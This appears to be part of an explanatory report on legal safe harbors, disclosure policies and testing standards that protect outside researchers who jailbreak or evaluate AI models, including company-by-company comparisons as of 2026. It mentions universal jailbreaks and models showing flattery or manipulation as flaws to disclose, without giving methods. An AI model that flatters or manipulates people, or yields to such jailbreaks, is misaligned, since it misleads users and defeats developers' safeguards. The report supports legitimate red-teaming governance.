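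HackerOne introduced a safe harbor for ordinary security research in 2022. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* explains why it wanted another for AI research. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said that the Justice Department's policy on good-faith security research doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research. HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on this.

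The safe harbor covers only AI systems that the adopting organization owns or controls. Suppose a bank adopts it for a customer-service chatbot that runs on Claude. The bank could promise not to sue a researcher who jailbreaks the chatbot, but it couldn't waive Anthropic's terms. The researcher would need to know whose model the chatbot uses, and the bank might not disclose that.

HackerOne named no adopters when it announced the framework. Its customer list includes Anthropic, but customers have to adopt the AI safe harbor separately. Those that do can display a banner on their HackerOne profile, so a researcher should look for one before relying on the promise.

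### A standard for the evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testing organizations, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations in its AEF-1 standard, which binds the evaluators who adopt it rather than developers. SecureBio, which helped develop the standard, has published an account of how it applies the rules. It accepts no funding that depends on the results, and it keeps control of its methods and conclusions. Developers see reports before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they can't have results removed for being unfavorable. If SecureBio redacts anything, it says whether the redactions materially affect the conclusions.

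Many of these rules are meant for evaluators who negotiate special access. An ordinary API customer doesn't negotiate with the developer or have to show it a draft. But readers still need to know who paid for the test and which model version and settings the evaluator used. Like ARC Prize, SecureBio looks for leaks by comparing scores on its private questions with scores on the rest.

AEF-1 also requires evaluators to publish a policy on how they disclose flaws. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 27, 2026, Transluce generally warns the developer about serious security problems, such as a universal jailbreak, and publishes within 60 days unless the two agree to wait longer. For behavior such as flattery or manipulation, it decides case by case whether to give the developer advance notice. This is sensible because developers may not know how to fix such behavior within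 60 days, and an early public warning could help people choose a safer product.

The policy also gives developers a reason to offer a safe harbor. Transluce may give no advance notice to a company that has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor, or that has a pattern of retaliating against researchers. Such a company could learn about a flaw at the same time as attackers do. This seems fair for behavioral flaws. Publishing a dangerous jailbreak without notice could also harm customers and the public, but Transluce can withhold details if publishing them would do more harm than good.

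### What companies offer in late 2026

No company's publicly known terms clearly provide everything the 2024 proposal asked for. The *AI Safety Index* is the broadest recent comparison of developers' safety practices, but none of its 37 indicators is specifically about safe harbors. The closest cover bug bounties (payments for reporting flaws) and support for outside safety research. On risk assessment, which includes bug bounties and external testing, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. The other four companies failed. The grades are based on evidence up to June 3, 2026, and don't show whether a company would sue a researcher or close their account.

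The table compares the protections that Longpre and colleagues found in early 2024 with later developments. "EU promise" means the code's rule against retaliation.

| Company | Protection in early 2024 | Later developments |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safe harbor for security research and "academic model safety research" | EU promise; invited red-teamers; 2025 business terms still ban bypassing safeguards |
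| Anthropic | Safe harbor for security research, with the company as judge | EU promise; disclosure policy for security flaws that limits testing to the minimum |
| Google | No safe harbor for model flaws beyond security | EU promise |
| Meta | Safe harbor for security and privacy flaws in Llama 2, with the company as judge | Bug bounties that cover catastrophic risks; no EU promise |
| Cohere | Attacks allowed if reported; no explicit legal promise | No change reported |
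| xAI and Mistral | Not surveyed | EU promise |

OpenAI's position is unclear. Its 2024 safe harbor seems to allow some academic jailbreak research, but the safeguards clause in its later business terms has no exception for research. A cautious researcher would ask for written permission. CyberScoop describes a safer route, a network of outside red-teamers whom OpenAI selects from applicants. But OpenAI commissions the work and chooses who does it, and some members contribute as little as five to ten hours a year.

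Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop described it in January 2026, protects research whose only purpose is to find a reportable vulnerability. Researchers may do no more than is "minimally required" to prove the flaw exists. They must coordinate with Anthropic before publishing, although the company says it supports their right to publish and only wants to agree on the timing.

The minimum-testing rule fits ordinary software, where a single successful break-in proves the flaw, but it fits AI evaluation poorly because measuring how often a jailbreak works takes many attempts. To report a rate, an evaluator has to keep testing after the first success, and might lose the rule's protection by doing so.

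Meta's bug bounties now reward reports about some catastrophic risks, while its Llama 2 safe harbor covered only data leaks and other security flaws. But a bounty pays people for finding the flaws a company wants to hear about, and doesn't necessarily protect those who find other kinds. Meta has also made no commitment under the European code.

Anthropic and OpenAI have meanwhile let a few embedded assessors into their offices, and these assessors negotiate their rights to publish. A person testing Claude or GPT-6 Astra from an ordinary account gets no such agreement. Researchers who want to test the API of a company that releases open-weight models, such as DeepSeek, still depend on that company's terms.
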